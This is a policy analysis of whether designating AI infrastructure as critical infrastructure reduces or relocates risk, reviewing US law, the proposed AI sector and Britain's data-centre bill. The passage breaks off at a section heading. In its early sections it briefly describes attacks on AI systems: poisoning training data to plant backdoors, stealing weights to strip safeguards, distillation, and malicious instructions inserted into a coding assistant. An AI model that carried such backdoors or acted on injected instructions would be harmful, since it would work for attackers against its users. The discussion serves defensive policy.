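# Designating AI infrastructure as critical, and whether this reduces risk or moves it

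## What it means to designate AI infrastructure as critical

Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, such as power grids and water systems, whose loss would gravely harm a country's security, economy, public health or safety. Private companies own much of it. A designation is a government's official decision that something counts as critical. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent candidate. Britain added data centres in September 2024, as ITPro reported in *Data centers will now be classed as critical national infrastructure*. In the United States, 16 sectors have the status. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a proposal from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges the president to add AI as a separate sector.

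The idea behind designation goes back to the years between the world wars. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how American and British theorists speculated that bombing the right industrial targets could win a war with few resources. Allied planners then struggled to find those targets, and the Axis economies often absorbed the loss of the ones the Allies hit. Present policy reflects this history in two approaches. One identifies the most important assets and hardens them. The other uses spare capacity and contingency plans to keep a service running when assets fail, so that no single asset matters as much. Designation fits the first approach more naturally because it starts from a list, but the duties that come with it can also serve the second.

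### What there is to protect

A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that a developer uses to train a model. The chips work in step, so small faults spread. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, losing 0.1 percent of data packets can stall a training run. If a fire or a missile destroys the cluster, the developer loses expensive hardware and the models it would have trained next, but existing models keep running elsewhere. An interruption mostly delays work. An intruder can also steal computing time, or infer secrets from a machine's power use and noise. Tampering is harder to detect. An attacker who adds malicious text to the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in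 models of quite different sizes.

Training produces the model weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model. Because the weights are a file, destroying or cutting off one copy does little harm if the developer has another. Theft leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall the stolen copy. The thief can then run the model outside the developer's monitoring, train away its safeguards or build a rival from it. Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should catch most sabotage but may well miss subversion.

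*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. The panel was small, and three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security assessments.

A serving system is the hardware and software that run a trained model for its users, which is called inference. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) contrasts training, which comes in long, concentrated bursts, with inference, which runs continuously and worldwide. An interruption therefore causes harm immediately, and destruction of the site causes harm for longer. The amount of harm depends on substitutability, meaning how much of the lost service others can supply and how soon. Thieves can take users' data from a serving system, or imitate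 the model by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers, which is called distillation. Attackers can also tamper with the system. In a near miss in July 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version of an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, but a syntax error stopped them from running.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives already take care of availability, since an outage costs the provider revenue, and that tampering is the neglected problem. The first claim is only partly convincing, because an outage also harms users such as a hospital that cannot work without the model, and the provider doesn't bear those losses. This gap between private and public loss is a large part of the case for designating any infrastructure as critical.

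### Sectors, entities and assets

Governments can designate as critical a whole industry (a sector designation), a single organisation (an entity designation), or a single facility or system, such as one data-centre campus (an asset designation).

Whether a designation applies to a sector, an organisation, an asset or a function strongly affects who gets attention. A sector can be defined broadly or narrowly. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include chip design, model developers, data centres and the platforms that deliver AI to customers, while American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a sector of AI data centres. Either definition groups small firms with very large ones. US policy tries to distinguish between them by identifying systemically important entities, which are organisations whose disruption could cause nationally significant, cascading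 harm. Designating an asset is more precise still, but it can cover a building and miss the software supplier that the building relies on. Some officials prefer to start with a function and then identify what it depends on. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience*, reports that the US Army and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are moving away from entity-level designations towards protecting particular defence capabilities.

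The effects of a designation depend on the law behind it. A designated sector usually gets a lead agency, channels for sharing information about threats, and priority help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and threat intelligence among the kinds of help provided, often for free. In its announcement, the British government also promised to support data centres in critical incidents.

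Duties attach more easily to entities because someone has to carry them out, and incident reporting is the clearest case. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* describes draft US rules under which covered organisations would report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. An organisation's sector and size can together determine whether it must report, so this duty combines the sector and entity levels. Security standards can apply to an entity or an asset, and inspections usually take place at a particular site. Emergency powers can also apply to assets. For example, the US Secretary of Energy can order operators of critical electric equipment to take specified measures during a declared grid emergency. Where designation speeds up permits, it helps individual building projects.

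Companies are likely to lobby for the help that comes with designation and against the duties. But the label may bring neither. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a commentator, Krell, who says Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". There is some recent evidence for this. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2025 the Trump administration abolished the legal framework for confidential talks between government and infrastructure owners. The 16 sectors nonetheless kept their critical status. A new programme followed in July 2026, but Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop it was still unclear whether it would improve on the old arrangements.

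### Permits and model rules

Designating AI infrastructure as critical is about the harm that follows when it fails. It is easily confused with the privileges that governments give data centre builders to get more capacity built. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* describes how, in early 2026, the US government began to treat data centres as "strategic infrastructure", with faster permits and access to federal land. The two policies can overlap, since a designation may also bring faster permits, but a government can grant permits without asking who depends on the data centre.

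Designation also differs from regulating AI models by capability. Capability rules address what a model could do, and they commonly use training computation as a proxy for that. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing rules of this kind and found that all of them take effect according to training computation and none attaches a duty to inference. Designation is based on how much people depend on a system. A modest model that sorts a country's emergency calls might be critical even though no capability rule covers it. A very powerful model still in the laboratory might not be, because it may have no outside users.

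The US statute defines critical infrastructure by the effects of its "incapacity or destruction". This definition fits the theft of a laboratory's model weights poorly, because theft could do grave harm without stopping any service.

### What counts as less risk

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a deliberate attack, threat is the likelihood that someone attempts it, vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm that follows. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm from one kind of attack on one node, meaning any facility, system, supplier or organisation that others depend on. The total risk is the sum of these expected harms across all nodes and kinds of attack, plus the expected harm from accidents and natural hazards.

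A worked example in the lexicon shows why the total matters. An attack on a system has a 5 percent chance of being attempted, guards fail to stop it 10 percent of the time, and security equipment fails 30 percent of the time. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 percent. A natural disaster has a 20 percent chance of damaging the same system, so the overall chance of damage is about 20.12 percent. If better guards halved the chance of a successful attack, the overall chance would fall only to about 20.06 percent. A designation aimed at spies and saboteurs could fully achieve its aim and still leave a service about as likely to fail as before.

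The multiplication is also harder to apply to attacks than to earthquakes, because attackers respond to precautions. DHS itself warns that where human choice is involved, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. A defender therefore cannot assume that threat will stay fixed while they reduce vulnerability. Formal models of attack and defence start from this problem.

DHS defines risk reduction as a decrease in risk through avoidance, control or transfer. Its example of transfer is a facility that improves its security and so makes another facility the more attractive target. This reduces risk for the first facility but may not reduce it for the country. It is more useful here to define risk reduction nationally, as a fall in either the total expected harm across designated and undesignated nodes or the chance of a catastrophic loss.

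One of those two measures can improve while the other worsens. In an invented example, ten small sites each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of one another, and each failure causes one unit of harm. Expected harm is one unit a year, and the chance of losing all ten together is one in ten billion. If everything moves into one fortified site with a 5 percent chance of failing, expected harm drops to half a unit, but the chance of losing everything rises to one in twenty. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose everything at once. Real sites are also less independent, because a common-mode failure, such as a faulty software update, can disable several supposedly separate systems together.

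### Five ways risk can move

Displacement is an attacker's switch from a protected target to a less protected one. If a developer strengthens the defences around its model weights, a foreign intelligence service may turn to a smaller company that hosts a licensed copy. DHS uses the broader term "threat shifting", which also covers attackers who wait, add resources or change their method. It observes that shifting is often easy for the attacker, but can take time and money, expose the attacker to detection, or end in a less important target. In those cases the defender has gained something. Shifting can also make matters worse if the new target is easier to hit or an attack on it would do more damage.

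In threshold avoidance, the operator, rather than the attacker, adapts by changing size, structure or location to stay outside a rule. A company might divide a training cluster among several linked sites, each just too small for the rule to cover. Rules on models already face a similar problem. *Beyond Training* describes four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability below a training-computation threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers.

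Even a rule that works as intended can cause concentration, where fewer providers or places hold more of the customers or functions. Hospitals might leave a small AI host for a large designated one because it looks safer, and then all lose service in the same outage. Compliance costs could also increase concentration if only large firms can afford them. The American Security Project argues that overlapping regulation already slows data-centre construction and drives market concentration, creating national single points of failure (nodes whose loss stops a service because nothing else can take over in time). Its objection is more to overlapping rules than to regulation itself, since it also wants federal security baselines.

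Upstream dependence means that several protected nodes rely on one supplier or service that the rule doesn't cover. Two well-guarded serving sites may draw power through the same lightly guarded substation, or reach their users through the same internet exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation names both substations and internet exchanges as chokepoints. Often the dependence existed long before the designation, so the risk has stayed where it was. Risk moves when an operator hands a function to an outside supplier to escape a duty, or when attackers who can no longer get into the site attack the substation instead.

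Finally, the type of harm can change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few very secure locations, which would make inference easier to monitor and probably make theft harder. But with fewer places to serve the model from, an accident at one of them would interrupt more users. Fewer thefts may be worth the added disruption, but a regulator who counts only thefts will miss the disruption.

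### Telling reduction from relocation

Suppose successful attacks on designated data centres halve after a new rule. To learn whether total risk fell, an analyst has to compare the harm the rule prevented at those sites with any harm it added elsewhere. The rule reduced total risk if the added harm is smaller, and only moved it if the two are equal. Each kind of movement should leave different evidence.

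| Way risk can move | Evidence of relocation | Evidence of reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Attacks rise at comparable undesignated nodes | Attacks there stay level, or attackers settle for lesser targets |
| Threshold avoidance | Operators cluster just below the limit or restructure after the rule | Sizes and structures follow the same pattern as before |
| Concentration | More customers depend on fewer providers, with no tested substitute | Customers can switch in time when a provider fails |
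| Upstream dependence | Failures of shared suppliers cause a growing share of the harm | Operators gain separate suppliers, or the rule reaches the shared one |
| Change in type of harm | One harm falls while another rises by as much or more | Theft, tampering and outages fall together, or the rise is clearly smaller |

This evidence means little without a comparison. AI use is growing, so incidents may rise even if the rule prevents some of them. Analysts would want to compare the rate of incidents, such as incidents per unit of service, with the rate among similar operators or countries that the rule does not cover. The rule must not have pushed attackers toward that comparison group, because the added incidents there would make the rule look more effective than it is.

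Reporting duties also make displacement harder to measure. Designated operators who must report incidents will report more of them, which can look like a rise in attacks. Undesignated operators may report nothing, so records are poorest where risk would move. Measuring displacement therefore requires data collected independently of the reporting rule, such as insurers' data or surveys that cover both groups.

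The risk of catastrophic losses is even harder to measure because they happen so rarely. A decade without one is consistent with either a low risk or a fairly high one. The evidence has to come indirectly, from maps of which nodes share a supplier and from exercises in which engineers switch off a site or provider to see whether the service keeps running.

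## United States law and the proposal for an AI sector

The public record up to early December 2026 shows no critical infrastructure sector for AI in the United States. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. A week later, CISA and two other agencies issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the statement described AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers as the key parts of one "ecosystem" and mentioned critical infrastructure providers separately. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that President Trump told the executive branch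 in September to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence".) The agencies probably would not have separated the two groups if AI had just become a sector. But they also counted "technology" among the critical sectors, and AI companies are already partly inside the critical infrastructure system.

### How a sector comes to exist

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the country. So a file of model weights could qualify, as could a building. The definition doesn't list industries. Presidents have designated the sectors by directive, most recently in April 2024, when President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22). The Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the list of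 sectors and recommends changes to the president, who could add AI by issuing a new memorandum, without a vote in Congress.

Each of the 16 sectors has a lead agency, or two that share the role.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
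| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture and Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

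A lead agency is a sector's everyday contact in government. Every two years it must assess the sector's main risks and write a plan for managing them. It also passes on threat intelligence and arranges technical help. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, does this work for the department's own sectors and coordinates the other lead agencies.

NSM-22 also directed CISA to keep a non-public list of systemically important entities. Agencies use it to decide where help should go first, and regulators should consider it, where appropriate, when they apply risk-management requirements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the memorandum prescribes no method for choosing the entities. A large cloud company or AI developer could already be on the list, because this kind of designation doesn't require a new sector.

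### Which duties are binding

Sector status creates few duties by itself. Under NSM-22, owners and operators keep the main responsibility for their own assets, and most of what the government offers them is voluntary, such as vulnerability scans and seats on sector councils. Lead agencies can impose security requirements only with powers that other laws already give them, and an agency without such powers has to ask Congress for them. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) overstates these agencies' authority when it says they can set minimum security requirements.

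Binding duties vary widely between sectors, and the Congressional Research Service's briefing gives two examples. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipeline security for years but preferred voluntary standards. In 2021, after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the agency ordered pipeline operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and submit the results of risk assessments. For chemical plants, binding rules gave way to voluntary ones. CISA enforced anti-terrorism standards at high-risk plants until July 2023, when the programme expired because a bill to extend it, which the House had passed by 409 votes to 1, stalled in the Senate. Chemicals remained a designated sector, but CISA could now only encourage the plants to maintain their security measures.

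Data centres are subject to binding federal security rules mainly when they have government contracts. According to the American Security Project, commercial clouds that host federal systems must meet the physical security and redundancy requirements of FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme. These requirements don't apply to commercial AI data centres in general, and no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to one. A data centre that serves a privately owned power company could face weaker federal requirements than one that hosts an agency's email.

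### Where AI companies already fit

The Congressional Research Service describes the information technology sector as including hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers. Chip designers, model developers and cloud companies seem to fit that description. The communications sector covers the wired, wireless and satellite links that connect data centres to each other and to their users. The Department of Homeland Security leads both sectors.

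This weakens one argument for a new sector. The American Security Project says that, because data centres lack their own designation, no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. CISA already has at least general responsibility for both. The report is more persuasive about dependencies. The Department of Energy leads the sector that supplies a data centre's electricity, while the Environmental Protection Agency leads the one that supplies its cooling water, and many of the water systems that serve large clusters are small utilities with few IT staff. NSM-22 gives CISA the job of analysing risks that cross sectors, but that job covers the whole economy. A lead agency for data centres would have more reason to find out which utility supplies each site's cooling water.

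Existing coverage is also dated. CISA's draft rule on incident reporting relies on sector descriptions from earlier plans. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that many of these descriptions date from 2015 and weren't meant to define sectors for regulation. Those from 2015 were also written without today's training clusters in mind.

### The incident-reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to imposing a binding duty across all 16 sectors. It requires CISA to write the reporting rule described earlier, which sets deadlines of 72 and 24 hours. The rule is not yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final version for White House review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still open on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule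 Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

CISA published its draft rule on cyber incident reporting in April 2024 and missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final version. It then aimed for May 2026 and later for September, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). Much of the delay concerns the draft's breadth. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) describes complaints that the draft conflicts with dozens of existing reporting rules. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and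 welcomed the delay, while the House Appropriations Committee urged CISA to finish promptly.

Under the draft, an organisation has to report incidents if it operates in one of the sectors and is too large to count as a small business. An organisation of any size also has to report if it meets criteria written for a particular sector, such as supplying certain IT products to the federal government. Companies decide for themselves which sector they belong to. A large AI developer would therefore probably have to report as an information technology company. Americans for Responsible Innovation presents incident reporting as a consequence of designating AI, but the draft rule would require it of the largest firms without designation. A new sector could add criteria written for AI that cover, for example, a small company that holds a copy of valuable weights. CISA might be able to write such criteria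 for the information technology sector too.

The draft also partly makes up for the 2001 definition's poor fit with the theft of model weights. According to the National Law Review, a substantial loss of confidentiality or integrity can make an incident reportable. Hackers who copied a laboratory's weights would cause a loss of confidentiality, and hackers who planted a backdoor would cause a loss of integrity. The government would learn of a theft through the company's report, whereas at present it may learn of one only if the company chooses to disclose it.

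### Four conditions for a new sector

A defence law for 2021 required Homeland Security to review the list of critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA proposed a framework for judging new candidates. Americans for Responsible Innovation restates the framework as four conditions: the candidate's parts must provide common functions to the economy, government or society; disruption must be debilitating; existing rules and institutions must be failing to manage the sector's risks; and the coordination that comes with designation must offer a real benefit. The organisation argues that AI meets all four, though its evidence is much better for some than for others.

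The proposal defines the sector by purpose, including any organisation or facility that exists mainly to develop, train, deploy or run AI. Other infrastructure counts if it was built for AI, such as a power plant on a data centre's campus. This definition works well for a training cluster but is harder to apply to a general cloud site that runs payroll software beside a language model, or to a factory that makes chips for both phones and AI servers. The American Security Project's sector of AI data centres has a clearer boundary, but it could leave out the developers who hold the model weights.

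Most of the evidence on whether disruption would be debilitating concerns how widely people use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI in reviewing drug applications, and banks have used it to detect fraud for more than a decade. The American Security Project counts over 440 "high-impact" uses in the public sector, meaning uses in which a system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security.

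None of this establishes what would happen if the systems stopped. A drug reviewer could go back to reading the file, though more slowly. A bank that screens millions of payments might have no manual substitute, but its fraud model may run on the bank's own computers and involve no frontier developer. Showing that the condition is met would require knowing which functions would stop, for how long, and whether another model could take over.

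A better argument is common-mode failure. Many products depend on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt, so a flaw in one could spread to everything built on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, has warned that this "algorithmic monoculture" could make failures correlated. Harm could plausibly become national this way, though nobody in this debate has measured how large it would be.

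Existing institutions leave gaps, but the government filled some of them in 2026 without creating a sector. In April the White House science office told agencies to share information with companies about foreign campaigns to distil American models. A June executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain powerful models before release, while forbidding any mandatory licence, according to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits. Most of these measures address the misuse of models. They do much less to protect a hospital when its model provider goes down, so the gap that matters for designation is still mostly unfilled.

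The benefit of coordination is harder to judge for the same reason. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities. The group followed from the June order and did not require an AI sector. It is meant to protect hospitals, banks and energy networks from weaknesses that AI can find. Protecting the AI companies themselves, or planning for the loss of one, would be a different task, and a sector council could help with it.

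### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed off the list

CISA's review considered adding two sectors, space systems and the bioeconomy, but NSM-22 added neither. In 2024, senior officials quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation told the press that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one didn't make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks "were not unique enough".

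Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI succeeds where both failed. The Defense Department already regulated military space systems and the Federal Communications Commission regulated communications satellites, while AI has no comparable authority. AI also faces threats that no other sector does, including poisoned training data, distillation and stolen weights.

The reply works for the bioeconomy and much less well for space. The officials' stated reason was that space was everywhere, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's case for AI rests heavily on how many other sectors use it. Someone who accepted the 2024 reasoning could say that the energy sector should look after AI in power grids and the financial sector should look after AI in banks. That reasoning was probably wrong, or at least incomplete. If ten sectors depend on the same three model providers, each sector's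 lead agency will examine its own sector's use of them, and none will have a strong reason to examine the providers. The same argument applies to satellites, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, made a version of it for space in 2023.

### The arguments over designation

Supporters of designation argue that companies can do only so much alone. AI developers have good commercial reasons to guard their secrets, but their protection "stops at the firm's perimeter", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A developer can't order an intelligence estimate on who is trying to steal its model weights, or inspect a nearby substation. Designation would give the industry a lead agency, a place in the national risk plan and its own list of systemically important entities.

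As an alternative to a presidential designation, the American Security Project suggests H.R. 5927, a bill in Congress that would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI infrastructure projects. The Act lets the government give priority to orders it considers vital for defence. The bill appears to be more a policy for building capacity than for protecting the services that depend on it.

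One objection is that designation achieves little without staff and money, and CISA has been losing staff. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports from spring 2025 that departures could eventually reach a third of the agency's workforce. By September that year, state officials were reporting less support from its regional offices and advisers. Resources were already short elsewhere. In 2023, officials at other lead agencies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they had little or no dedicated money for the role. Among those agencies, only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for tracking whether its efforts worked. In March 2025, Homeland Security also closed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, along with several other advisory bodies.

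The June 2026 executive order directed the government's personnel office to expand the routes for hiring and placing cybersecurity specialists. This is a sign of rebuilding, but the directive applies across the government and doesn't guarantee that CISA will recover the expertise it lost.

Supporters accept the problem. The American Security Project asks for more funding and staff at CISA in the same recommendation as the new sector, and Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to build federal capacity. A president can create a sector alone, but only Congress can pay for it, and creating the sector is much cheaper and quicker than building that capacity. If the sector were created without the funding, customers might assume that someone was overseeing AI providers when hardly anyone was.

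Designation may also matter less to cooperation than its supporters think. According to the Congressional Research Service, space companies founded a centre for sharing threat information in 2019, although space has never been a designated sector. Food and agriculture was a designated sector when its centre closed in 2008 for lack of users, and the industry relaunched it only in 2023. A 2013 study found strong communities of interest in fewer than half of the 16 sectors, mostly where companies had good trade associations and faced specific threats to themselves. Frontier AI has few developers, and each has model weights that a foreign government might want. If the same pattern holds, they would probably cooperate fairly well with or without designation.

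Another objection is that an AI sector would overlap with existing ones. A large cloud company could belong to two sectors, with two sets of councils and possibly two lead agencies. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already play significant roles in AI policy, so even choosing a lead agency could be difficult. The American Security Project replies that the overlap already exists, because data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and that a single sector would simplify the arrangement. That is only partly right, because a new sector wouldn't remove a bank's data centre from financial regulation or a power supplier from energy regulation.

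A subsector might answer more of the objection. Under NSM-22, the Secretary of Homeland Security recommends subsectors as well as sectors, and election infrastructure is already a subsector. It has had its own coordinating council, and in early 2025 the National Association of Secretaries of State praised the briefings and security assessments that election offices had received through the partnership. An AI subsector within information technology could have its own council and risk plan while CISA remained in charge. It would attract less attention than a seventeenth sector, which supporters might consider a serious drawback, but it would avoid a contest over who leads.

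Compliance costs could also favour the largest firms. The American Security Project would limit the new sector to the largest and most strategic sites, using a threshold from an earlier executive order. The draft CIRCIA rule similarly exempts many small companies. Such limits protect small operators but give companies a reason to stay below the threshold.

The help that comes with designation could concentrate the market even if the duties don't. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to identify AI's systemically important entities and give them priority for resources, which would give customers one more reason to prefer a large provider. Exempting small firms from duties does nothing to reduce that advantage. Giving them access to the same help would do more to reduce it, but would also take more of an understaffed agency's resources.

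SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designation but warns that the duties imposed could create a "compliance ceiling", where companies satisfy a checklist and then stop. It argues for flexible standards built around recovery, because it assumes attackers will sometimes get in. Such standards suit outages well but do little about stolen model weights, since restoring a system from a backup doesn't remove the thief's copy.

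### Where federal policy is heading

The Trump administration has been moving away from the framework that an AI sector would join. In March 2025, an executive order called for a review of NSM-22 and asked states to take on more responsibility for preparedness. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, continues in this direction by calling for simpler governance across infrastructure sectors and fewer redundant advisory bodies. A seventeenth sector with its own councils would go against this general approach. The strategy treats AI as something to build and use, and does not create an AI sector.

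The strategy reserves federal action for disruptions that states lack the means to handle, or that need a response no private company can coordinate alone. The failure of a major model provider would probably qualify, because its customers would be spread across the country and no state could restore the service.

It also plans a National Risk Register to guide decisions by government, industry and citizens. In October ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that CISA would analyse infrastructure data to support the White House's work on the register. For AI, the register might matter more than a sector would, because it could compare the loss of a model provider with the loss of a port or a pipeline. Its value depends largely on which risks it includes. The strategy calls for estimates based on realistic assessments rather than "extreme,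 speculative, or fantastical scenarios". That is sensible for floods, which have a long record, but nobody has yet seen a hostile state subvert a model that thousands of organisations use, and a register that relied on past events would omit that risk.

The government has meanwhile replaced part of the partnership system it abolished in 2025. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the new arrangement as four types of advisory council through which infrastructure owners and agencies exchange information about threats. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend. Confidentiality will be important if AI developers are to take part, because a frank discussion of how someone might steal model weights would help a thief. Media reports from before the launch, cited by the Congressional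 Research Service, suggested that the new structure would allow more latitude for open meetings and records than the old one.

CISA already treats AI security as part of its work. According to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026), CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has said the agency will work on securing AI models, using AI in cyber defence, and making sure organisations understand the governance and data risks.

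Jamison reports that CISA and the Army plan to set targets for how well operators recover after an attack, as part of their shift in focus from entities to particular defence capabilities. If other sectors made the same shift, officials could start from CISA's list of 55 national critical functions. The agency's definition of these functions covers "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction", which applies to a tampered model more easily than the 2001 statute does.

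Such an approach could cover AI even without an AI sector. The Pentagon, for example, is extending a system called Maven across its command and control. An official who traced what that capability depends on would soon identify the data centres that run it and the power lines that supply them. The official would have much less reason to look at a laboratory's training cluster or an unreleased model's weights, because no current capability depends on either.

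## Designation rules in Britain, the European Union and Asia-Pacific

Several governments outside the United States already impose security duties on data centres and cloud services, or soon will. Their rules differ most in what triggers them. A bill in Britain uses a site's electrical capacity, while the European Union (EU) mainly uses an operator's sector and size. Financial regulators consider how many banks and insurers rely on a supplier, and Australia considers who a data centre's customers are. Each trigger covers a different part of the AI industry. A large training cluster uses a lot of power but may have no outside customers, while a small company that serves a model to hospitals may use very little power.

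### Britain's designation and the bill that followed

Britain designated data centres as critical in September 2024, but this placed no new obligations on operators. The law still set no minimum requirements for data centres' cybersecurity or operational resilience, according to *UK plans major cyber security reforms*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add some and is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

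Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends regulations from 2018, which already apply to cloud computing and to sectors such as energy and health. It makes data centres above certain sizes an "essential service". According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the rules would cover a standalone data centre once its rated IT load, the power normally supplied to its computing equipment, reaches 1 megawatt. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for an enterprise data centre, which an organisation runs only for its own needs. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* says the enterprise threshold is higher because a failure at a smaller enterprise site is less likely to affect services that many people use. Operators based abroad would also be covered if they provide the service in Britain.

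Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise operators. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that Ofcom would share formal responsibility with the technology secretary. Operators would have to identify themselves to Ofcom, give it information and take proportionate security measures. After a significant incident, they would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, then tell any customers it was likely to have harmed. They would also have to report incidents that compromise a system without interrupting service, which could include the theft of model weights from a data centre.

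Genuine warnings to customers often ask them to change passwords or check their accounts, as fraudulent ones do. Business Quarter cites a survey of 1,000 British adults, commissioned by the email company Exclaimer, in which 46 percent had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Criminals could imitate the notices, and customers could ignore real ones, unless operators agree on a trusted channel beforehand.

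Many cloud companies run data centres only to deliver their own cloud services, which the 2018 regulations already cover. According to Mondaq, Microsoft has asked for an explicit exclusion so that it doesn't face two sets of duties for the same operations.

### What a megawatt threshold catches

Electrical capacity is a reasonable way to find large AI sites. The government estimates that Britain will need 6,000 megawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centres today. To keep even a 100-megawatt training cluster outside the rule, a developer would have to split it among at least eleven enterprise sites, each below the 10-megawatt limit and with its own power and cooling, and connect them with very fast links. Few companies would go to such expense to avoid reporting to Ofcom.

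Capacity is a much worse guide to where someone could steal model weights. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 to 15 kilowatts, so a site just under 1 megawatt could hold dozens of them. Many models need only one such server to run, so a thief could steal the same weights from that site as from a developer's largest campus.

Capacity also does not show how much harm an outage would do. A UK government policy paper supports the new duties by citing that 28 percent of British businesses, and 62 percent of large ones, rely on data centre services. These figures, like the American ones on AI use, measure reliance rather than harm.

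### Critical suppliers and AI developers

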